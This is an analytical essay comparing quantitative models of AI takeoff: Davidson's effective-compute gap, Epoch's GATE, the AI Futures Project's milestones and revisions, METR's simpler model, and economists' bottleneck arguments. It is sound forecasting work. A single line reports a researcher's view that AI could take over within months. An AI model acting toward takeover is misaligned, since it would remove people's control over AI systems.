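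Both ratios are estimated to be above 1, but the range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52 and the range for capability is 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the capability ratio did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too weak for a precise forecast. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

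The efficiency result is so close to the threshold that a reasonable change in one input reverses it. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power used for experiments and assume that total effort triples each year. With their growth rate, his efficiency returns would be 0.84. Replacing METR's older doubling time of 131 days with its November figure of 3.6 months would raise capability returns to about 4.1, but that wouldn't matter if efficiency is the bottleneck.

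The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. But in METR's results, success falls gradually with task length, and in the worker survey it hardly fell at all. The model also omits computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck and has no generation time. As in the standard equation, every lasting acceleration leads to a singularity, so the model can't represent the slower kinds of super-exponential growth that Ord considers more likely.

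Tadepalli points out another limit. If AI became better than the best human at choosing research directions, in his model that would appear only as greater efficiency on a task AI could already do. The model also always leaves some tasks to humans, so it can't describe what happens once AI does all of the research.

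## Davidson's model: from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them

Unlike Tadepalli's model, the model in Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, includes full automation. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The median takeoff time in his simulations is about three years.

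A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's choice of how to fix a leak counts, but the physical work doesn't. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task. AI that does well on a written version of a task, as in the worker survey, may still fall short of this standard.

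Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and by the time it reaches 50% it might already have transformed the economy. About half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion goes to workers, so AI that took over 20% of their work would add roughly $10 trillion a year. In 2023 he judged from the size of the AI market that the automated share was still below 1%.

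### A gap of 10,000 times

The model measures progress by the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling any of the three doubles the total. Davidson assumes that, with enough computing power, the algorithms of 2020 could have trained AI to do every cognitive task. His best guess is that this would have taken 10³⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), about 300 billion times the largest training run he cites. Training AI to do 20% of the tasks would have taken 10³², or 10,000 times less. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap, and thinks it could be as low as 10 or as high as 100 million.

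Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. If crossing the gap takes two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the gap is about 90,000. He also cites data suggesting that a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. If that relationship held far beyond the data, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large needs roughly 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be only about 100.

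The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity, so it doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are. AI might automate 20% of work through speed and memory alone, long before it could do the rest, which would widen the gap. But the gap could also be narrower, because the tasks in a job are often so entangled that automating a fifth of them requires a system almost as capable as one that could do the whole job.

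The model also needs the compute requirements for other levels of automation. With the best-guess inputs, automating 5% of tasks takes 1/27 of the effective compute needed to automate 20%, and automating 50% takes 52 times as much as automating 20%. Going from 50% to 100% takes another 190-fold increase.

### How quickly the gap closes

Davidson expects investment to surge once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, because investors will then see how much money is at stake. After that, he assumes worldwide spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the largest training run uses a rapidly rising share of those chips until that share reaches a cap.

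Davidson models computing power per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms with the same kind of idea-production equation that Ord's analysis examines, fitted to past data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. For algorithms, the figure is 1.25 doublings. With the spending he forecasts, computing power per dollar doubles about every three years at first and then faster, while algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.2 years.

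Together these trends raise effective compute about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year once the largest run's share of the chips stops rising. At those rates, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about 8 years. A more detailed simulation with delays and other complications gives 12 years. Both figures exclude any help from AI. When AI does a growing share of the research and also raises economic output, the time falls to about 5 years.

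Davidson explains this saving with a simple calculation. Let x be the share of tasks that people still have to do. When AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and research goes twice as fast. When AI does nine tenths, it goes ten times as fast, so the speed is 1/x. At a constant speed of 1, going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 takes 0.8 units of time. At a speed of 1/x, it takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, or 2.5 times less. The last half of the tasks accounts for 39% of that time and the last tenth for less than 2%.

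### Smooth progress in under a year

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen values. He threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate much more than it did in 2023, which lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The next table gives takeoff times in years. The middle column uses runs where the median compute requirement for full automation was about 100,000 times lower.

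| Percentile | Main simulations | Lower compute requirement | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson's own estimates are more spread out than the simulation results. He adds some probability of a sudden jump in capability, which the model can't produce, and allows for slower progress because companies take time to gather data, deploy AI and move staff to new tasks.

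The model produces takeoffs of less than a year without any jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but would be terrifying to ski down. If the gap is only tenfold and effective compute grows fivefold a year, crossing it takes about 17 months. With help from AI, which makes growth 2.5 times faster on average, it would take 7 months. A takeoff this fast is most likely if full automation is relatively easy, because the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips and developers could increase that share quickly.

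Under Davidson's definition, companies may need up to a year to adapt their work to AI that can do 20% of tasks. In a takeoff this fast, AI could reach 100% of tasks before they finished, so very little of the $10 trillion would have shown up in economic statistics as a warning.

Davidson thinks that once AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional, it would probably take less than a year to become far better than people at nearly all of them. AI labour would increase research effort on algorithms more than tenfold, although slow experiments and months-long training runs could slow progress.

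### Ten tasks and one bottleneck

How much AI helps before it can do everything depends on how tasks combine into output. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. For ten equally important tasks, it is

output = (average of x₁^ρ, x₂^ρ, …, x₁₀^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Each x is the amount of one task that gets done, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is above 1, output can grow without limit even if one task never improves. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a task that doesn't improve is a bottleneck that caps output. Economists call such a task a weak link.

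Suppose all ten tasks start at 1 and AI makes nine of them 100 times more productive. If substitution is easy, with σ = 2, then ρ is 0.5 and the formula averages square roots. Nine tasks contribute 10 each and one contributes 1, so the average is 9.1 and output is 9.1², or about 83. If substitution is poor, with σ = 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula averages reciprocals. Nine tasks contribute 0.01 each and one contributes 1, so the average is 0.109 and output is 1/0.109, or about 9.2.

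In both cases the tenth task stays at 1. If AI can do the other nine alone, their workers could all move to the tenth task and raise it to 10:

| Elasticity σ | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if all workers move to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 87 |
| 0.67 | 28 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 26 |

At σ = 0.3, with no workers moving between tasks, output would remain at about 2.7 even if the nine tasks became infinitely productive. Making all ten tasks 100 times more productive would raise output to 100. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last task.

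Davidson uses a σ of about 0.67 for cognitive tasks. In a simplified version of his model, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the remaining tasks, and by at most the cube of that, which would take unlimited AI labour. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8. With a σ of 0.3, the upper limit would fall from 8 to 2.7, but the lower limit would still be 2.

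The 2.5-fold reduction in takeoff time uses only the lower limit, so poor substitution alone wouldn't remove it. The reduction depends on whether researchers whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones, and on whether research runs short of something other than labour, such as computing power for experiments.

### Why economists expect slower growth

The economists' case for bottlenecks goes back to William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so efficient that food now accounts for a small part of spending, while services whose productivity is hard to raise take up more. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year, so people eventually do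 almost none of them. Yet growth stays steady instead of exploding, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

This also affects how to read Davidson's 20%, which weights tasks by their 2020 value. Once AI makes a task cheap, that task's share of spending falls below its 2020 weight. By the time AI could do 80% of tasks by 2020 value, the remaining fifth might account for most spending.

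Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify the argument using a σ of 0.3. They calculate that if AI did all the work now done by software infinitely well, US output would rise by less than 2%, because software is about 2% of the economy. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share that goes to cognitive labour, would raise output by less than 20%. With a σ of 0.67, the same formula implies that output would more than double. These calculations hold the amount of every other task fixed, so they omit the gain from moving workers to those tasks.

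Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence gives automation a larger role. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". The result also depends on σ, and the loss is 57% when σ is 0.1.

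In their forecasts, automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In that case, an economy that can eventually automate everything and one that must leave 3% of tasks to people follow almost the same path for 75 years. In their faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

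Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement over AI's economic effects to weak links. But how quickly those links disappear matters as much as how severely they limit growth. Davidson's model also has bottlenecks, yet it reaches explosive growth much sooner than Jones and Tonetti's because all cognitive tasks become automatable within a few years of the first 20%. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on decades of experience with earlier machines. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes that pace, expecting earlier automation to bring growth of at least 30% by 2040.

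History is a reasonable guide if AI resembles earlier machines, but no earlier machine could take over research in general. The economists are more convincing about physical work. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient at night. AI that could do 100% of cognitive tasks still couldn't do much of this work. It could therefore transform AI research, which needs little physical labour, well before it transformed the economy.

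Bottlenecks that slow economic growth may not delay the dangers of AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging a single link in a chain can do great harm. Someone could use AI that is superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system, even if that AI did little for growth.

### GATE: when investment responds to automation

Epoch AI adopted Davidson's gap in its economic model, *GATE* (2025). Users choose how much effective compute full automation requires and how wide the gap is. Automation stays at its present level until effective compute reaches the bottom of the gap. Each tenfold increase within the gap then automates the same additional share of tasks. If almost nothing is automated at the start and the gap is a factor of 10,000, each tenfold increase adds about 25 percentage points.

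In Davidson's model, investment jumps when AI reaches a set level. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner instead divides the world's output between consumption, chips, other equipment and research to make people as well off as possible over time. As AI automates more tasks, output grows, which pays for more chips and research and so leads to further automation. The planner can also choose between training a larger model and running a smaller one for longer on each task.

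The default σ is about 0.61, the middle of a range from published estimates for whole economies. In the ten-task example, that gives an output of 19 if workers stay in their tasks and 63 if they move. Users can choose between the same two extremes for the whole economy. By default, workers move freely to tasks AI can't yet do. In the alternative, anyone whose task AI takes over stops working for good. Real economies are somewhere in between, since retraining is possible but takes time.

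*GATE* makes more conservative assumptions than Davidson's model about technological progress outside AI, but less conservative ones about investment in research. It has no general technological progress outside AI, so AI can't speed up growth by making discoveries in medicine or materials. Epoch AI left this out partly because such feedback often leads to infinite growth, which the planner's calculations can't handle. The planner invests in research based on its full benefit to society, whereas a company would count only its own profits, so Epoch AI added an option that reduces the return on research.

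The list of tasks is also fixed, and tasks differ only in how much computing power they need, so the model can't represent AI that masters office work but struggles with robotics, or new kinds of work that appear as old ones disappear. Davidson's measure has a similar weakness, since AI could automate everything people were paid for in 2020 while people still worked in jobs that didn't exist then. Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by defining tasks so broadly that they never change. Tilling the soil, for example, is the same task whether a farmer uses an ox or a GPS-guided tractor.

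### What has changed since 2023

The inputs to Davidson's model have changed more than its structure. In the original version, effective compute initially grew about 2.5-fold a year. A 2025 update used newer estimates from Epoch AI, which put growth at about 12-fold a year, with four- to fivefold from physical computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Without any help from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes ten years at the old rate and less than four at the new one. This change alone moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to 2034.

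The update also lowered the compute requirement. It assumed that the best systems of late 2024, with an effective compute of about 10²⁷, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. If Davidson's spacing between levels of automation is kept, full automation would need about 2 × 10³², 5,000 times less than he had guessed. With both changes, the model reaches full automation in late 2028, or in 2035 with cautious inputs and 2026 with aggressive ones. The 2026 date now looks wrong, because AI still did poorly in METR's November tests at designing evaluations, which is part of AI research.

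The 2.5% is a guess informed by METR's tests and interviews with researchers, but the dates don't depend much on it. With 1% instead, full automation would need about 5 × 10³², and 12-fold annual growth would make up the difference in less than half a year. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is also uncertain, as Ho and colleagues' wide range of estimates shows. The size of the gap is one of the two inputs that affect takeoff speed most, and the update's central forecast kept Davidson's value of 10,000.

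The size of the largest training run may also have become a poorer measure of capability. Davidson expected that letting AI think for longer could replace some training, and estimated that this might cut the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Reasoning models have since made longer thinking routine. A growth model based only on the size of training runs would miss part of the progress from reasoning models.

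One critic found a flaw in how the original code spaces the levels of automation. If the compute estimate for the hardest tasks rises 1,000-fold while the estimate for 20% of tasks stays the same, the code lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks. AI then reaches 6% of tasks, and the surge in investment begins, about 2.5 years earlier. Evidence that hard tasks need more compute shouldn't lower the estimate for easy ones, so the critic rewrote that part of the code to make the requirements below 20% independent of the gap between 20% and 100%.

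The same critic disputes Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives sooner. That follows if only the gap changes. But if progress slowed after the first 20% because developers ran short of good training data, investors might pull out, and takeoff would be slower and later. Davidson's model can't show this because it leaves out training data, as does *GATE*.

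Davidson has since worked with economists on bottlenecks. In 2025 he, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a paper on whether automating AI research would be enough to cause a growth explosion. Jones and Tonetti cite it among the studies that treat explosive growth as a serious possibility when AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, so the two sides now use much of the same mathematics.

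Davidson's model and GATE still have no reliable way to estimate how much compute full automation needs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places both in a line of forecasts that began with comparisons between computers and the human brain. Hans Moravec, one of the pioneers, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040.

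## The AI Futures Project's model: from time horizons to a forecast of takeoff

Davidson's model and *GATE* both begin with a guess about how much effective compute full automation needs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to get that number from a trend in test results instead. Its model, published in December 2025, extends METR's time horizons until AI can replace a company's programmers. It then estimates how quickly such AI would take over the rest of AI research and overtake people at nearly everything else. The model has four main milestones:

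| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all of a leading AI company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

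### How long a horizon does an automated coder need?

METR plots horizons against release dates, but the computing power and research behind progress may not keep growing at today's pace. The model therefore plots horizons against effective compute. It extends that trend until the 80% success horizon reaches the length the forecasters think an automated coder needs. The effective compute at that point is the requirement for the first milestone.

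The required time horizon is a guess. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and the discussion below it give figures of 3 years and about 125 years of human work, the longer from Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had cut his figure from three years to one, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One reader objected that AI could automate most coding long before its time horizon reached even three years. Another defended a long requirement because it allows for what programmers know but never write down.

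The forecasters also have to decide whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the last. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes and uses a first doubling time of four months and a work year of 2,000 hours. It simplifies the model by measuring doublings in calendar time.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Time if all doublings take 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
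|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.1 | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 years | 13.7 | 4.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 125 years | 19.1 | 6.4 years | 2.9 years |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time, requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of 3 for the automated coder delays its arrival by about 21 months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the delay is only about four months, because the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 calendar years.

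Kokotajlo prefers to assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. He argues that AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of any length, which means an infinite horizon, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. This is a reason to expect the trend to bend at some point, but it doesn't show when. METR's results so far don't show when either, because several very different curves fit them about equally well. In December 2025, assuming instead that every doubling takes the same time moved the forecast from Kokotajlo's model from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024.

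### Adding research judgement

Automated coders would speed up only part of AI research. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The model combines it with the number of experiments a company can run:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is the efficiency of the company's software, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Throughput depends on both coding and computing power for experiments, so each extra programmer helps less. The forecasters' 90% range for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times.

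In the model, research taste determines how much value a researcher gets from an experiment, and a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much as a median one. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI systems replace any researchers whose taste is worse than theirs. Once they have replaced everyone, better taste leads to better software, which improves taste again.

As in Ord's analysis, whether this loop accelerates on its own depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. If computing power stays fixed and taste grows in proportion to S^m, the second equation becomes dS/dt = kS^(1+m−β), so doublings get shorter when m is greater than β. With the model's central values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 5% longer than the last. Taste doubles once for every four doublings of efficiency, so each doubling of taste takes about 20%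 longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

Progress can still be fast without that acceleration, because companies keep adding chips. In 26% of Lifland's simulations, superintelligence arrived within a year of an automated coder, and in 43% it arrived within three years. He raised the second figure to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

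The early part of the model has the most data behind it, mainly METR's time horizons and estimates of growth in computing power. For research taste, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved from median to top human performance on other measures, and asked 12 people how much researchers differ in it. They call the final conversion from AI research ability to general ability very rough. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when the automated coder will arrive.

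### Eighteen months, mostly at the end

A much simpler calculation covers the same ground from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses it to study whether rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI. F is a capability index, set to 0 for the automated coder and 1 for top-expert-dominating AI, and t is the time in months:

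dF/dt = c × 10^F × 2^(t/12)

The factor 10^F makes research ten times as fast at the end of the path as at the start, given the same computing power. The factor 2^(t/12) doubles research capacity every year, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research.

Dividing by 10^F and integrating both sides gives

(1 − 10^(−F))/ln 10 = c × (12/ln 2) × (2^(t/12) − 1)

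The left side is the accumulated research needed to reach F. It is 0.391 for the whole path and 0.297 for the first half of the index, so the first half takes 76% of the research. If the whole path takes 18 months, c is 0.0123 and the last bracket equals 1.83 at the end. The bracket reaches 76% of that value after 15.1 months, so the second half of the index takes just under three months.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
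|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Pace compared with the start | 1 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 15 | 28 |

The path would take 81 months with neither source of acceleration, 30 with growing research capacity alone, and 32 with better AI researchers alone. A company that noticed the danger only halfway along the index would have little time left to slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses the same model to calculate that a company that slowed down from the start by halving research's share of its computing power would lengthen the path only from 18 months to 22.1.

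The 18-month figure is not evidence for a fast takeoff, because Gan took it from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose c to match it. The equation adds only the uneven split, which depends on the assumption that research becomes ten times as fast. If research became three times as fast, the halfway point of an 18-month path would come after 13.3 months.

### From AI 2027 to 2032 and back

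The group became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

The December 2025 model made the forecast about five years later. With Lifland's median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in December 2031. The scenario's horizon-based model had predicted January 2027. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug exaggerated AI's early help. Slower growth in chips and staff added a year, and so did the need for computing power to run experiments. Revised inputs, mostly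 about time horizons, accounted for the rest.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from around the end of 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. Lifland's August median was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

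By then the group preferred another method to time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. A simple version with Kokotajlo's inputs sets uplift at 2 in August 2026 and at 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

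The endpoint is easier to justify when measured by uplift than by time horizon, but the starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4.

### METR's simpler model

METR criticised the use of horizons more directly in February. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It points out that the larger model's date for the automated coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets. METR's version doesn't use horizons at all:

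dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's simple calculation, researchers move to the remaining tasks, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 100. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power matter.

The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. If the curve's steepness is in the middle of METR's range, raising f from 50% to 99% takes about 490,000 times as much effective compute. METR assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year. At that rate, going from 50% to 99% takes about five years. METR thought AI could already do between a quarter and half of the tasks in January 2026, so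 this rough calculation comes close to the full model's median of 2032.

METR deliberately chose cautious assumptions. Its model leaves out accelerating time horizons and a final stage in which AI needs no people. Most simulations still give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. But the model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it can't be used to estimate how fast AI would improve after overtaking the best researchers.

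### The update of 10 November 2026

In early November METR published an estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, with most of the speedup due to AI. Within days Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward sharply. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

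They calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
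| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than the table suggests, because most of them draw on data from one company. The last method is the least convincing, because it keeps only a small, unusual minority of simulations from a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong, for reasons Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish. When they also required the simulations to match a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

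A factor of 1.7 is also hard to reconcile with METR's February equation. With α at 0.2, within METR's range, automation alone would have to multiply effective labour by 14 to speed up research 1.7 times, which means AI would have to do 93% of the tasks. Even with α at 0.35, the top of the range, it would have to do 78%. Either automation advanced enormously in ten months, or labour matters more than METR assumed, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

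Other forecasters have also changed their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a smooth takeoff in 2021, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. The round-up also has a section on the many sceptics.

### Do real research tasks fit the forecast?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasters rely on tidy tests when they could use records of real work. He converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with horizons for the same companies' internal work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At the pace of *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114. He calculated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best system on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore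 be about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers how agents speed up the company's research and where they remain unreliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
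| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents that fail this often can still be worth paying for. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

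Fitting a METR-style curve to the two figures for each month gives a rough estimate of the time horizons. At 50% success, the horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. At 80%, it rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but they are close to Naam's. The same records can therefore yield both the rapid growth that forecasters describe and the slow growth that Naam describes, depending on the success rate used.

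Naam considers three objections in an addendum: ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October horizon at 80% success on the remaining tasks would be about half an hour instead of 16 minutes, which would explain only a factor of two of the 33-fold difference.

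Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had estimated a much smaller gap. It estimated that horizons on random internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it found horizons about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Horizons vary so much by task that a single one is a poor description of what AI can do in a company.

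A constant gap would affect the forecast less than Naam's ratios suggest. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. It is also less than the 42-fold difference between horizon requirements of 3 and 125 years, so a forecaster who uses the longer requirement has already allowed for a gap of that size. Naam says the gap keeps widening, which would damage the forecast much more. But the November update relies mainly on the measured speed-up at Anthropic, which better evidence about horizons wouldn't directly refute.

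### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts the next step in the AI Futures Project's model, from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI. In the model, this step is one more research problem, but people who expect slower progress often think it depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields. Faster research at Anthropic is therefore not evidence against their view.

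In a variant of the model, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits research taste into two skills. The first is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check fairly quickly. The second is judging whether the thing measured has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves to February 2029. Both rates are assumptions, but METR's results on hard-to-mark tasks make it plausible that the second skill improves more slowly.

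Kokotajlo had answered a broader version of this objection in December 2025. He thought AI might well be unable to learn on the job or from little data, but that it might not need these abilities to automate AI research. Much larger versions of current systems could perhaps do that first and then find methods for both kinds of learning. His reply is more convincing for abilities that researchers can develop inside a company than for judgement that depends on results from hospitals, factories or courts, whose timing researchers don't control.

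That pace is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published on the same day as the November update. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

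Much of this is compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecast, which is about what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Lifland and colleagues make their August dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. An AI company can reorganise its research far more quickly than a hospital system can change how it treats patients, so slow institutions need not delay the first two milestones. They could delay the third if AI has to learn from work in those institutions before it can match their best experts.

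## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic: has AI begun to speed up its own development

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in November 2026 mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely with the help of AI. Most of the evidence for METR's estimate is secret, and the public evidence has several possible explanations.

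### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic measures its progress with an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. The company combines these with Epoch AI's public data, but the two overlap little, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

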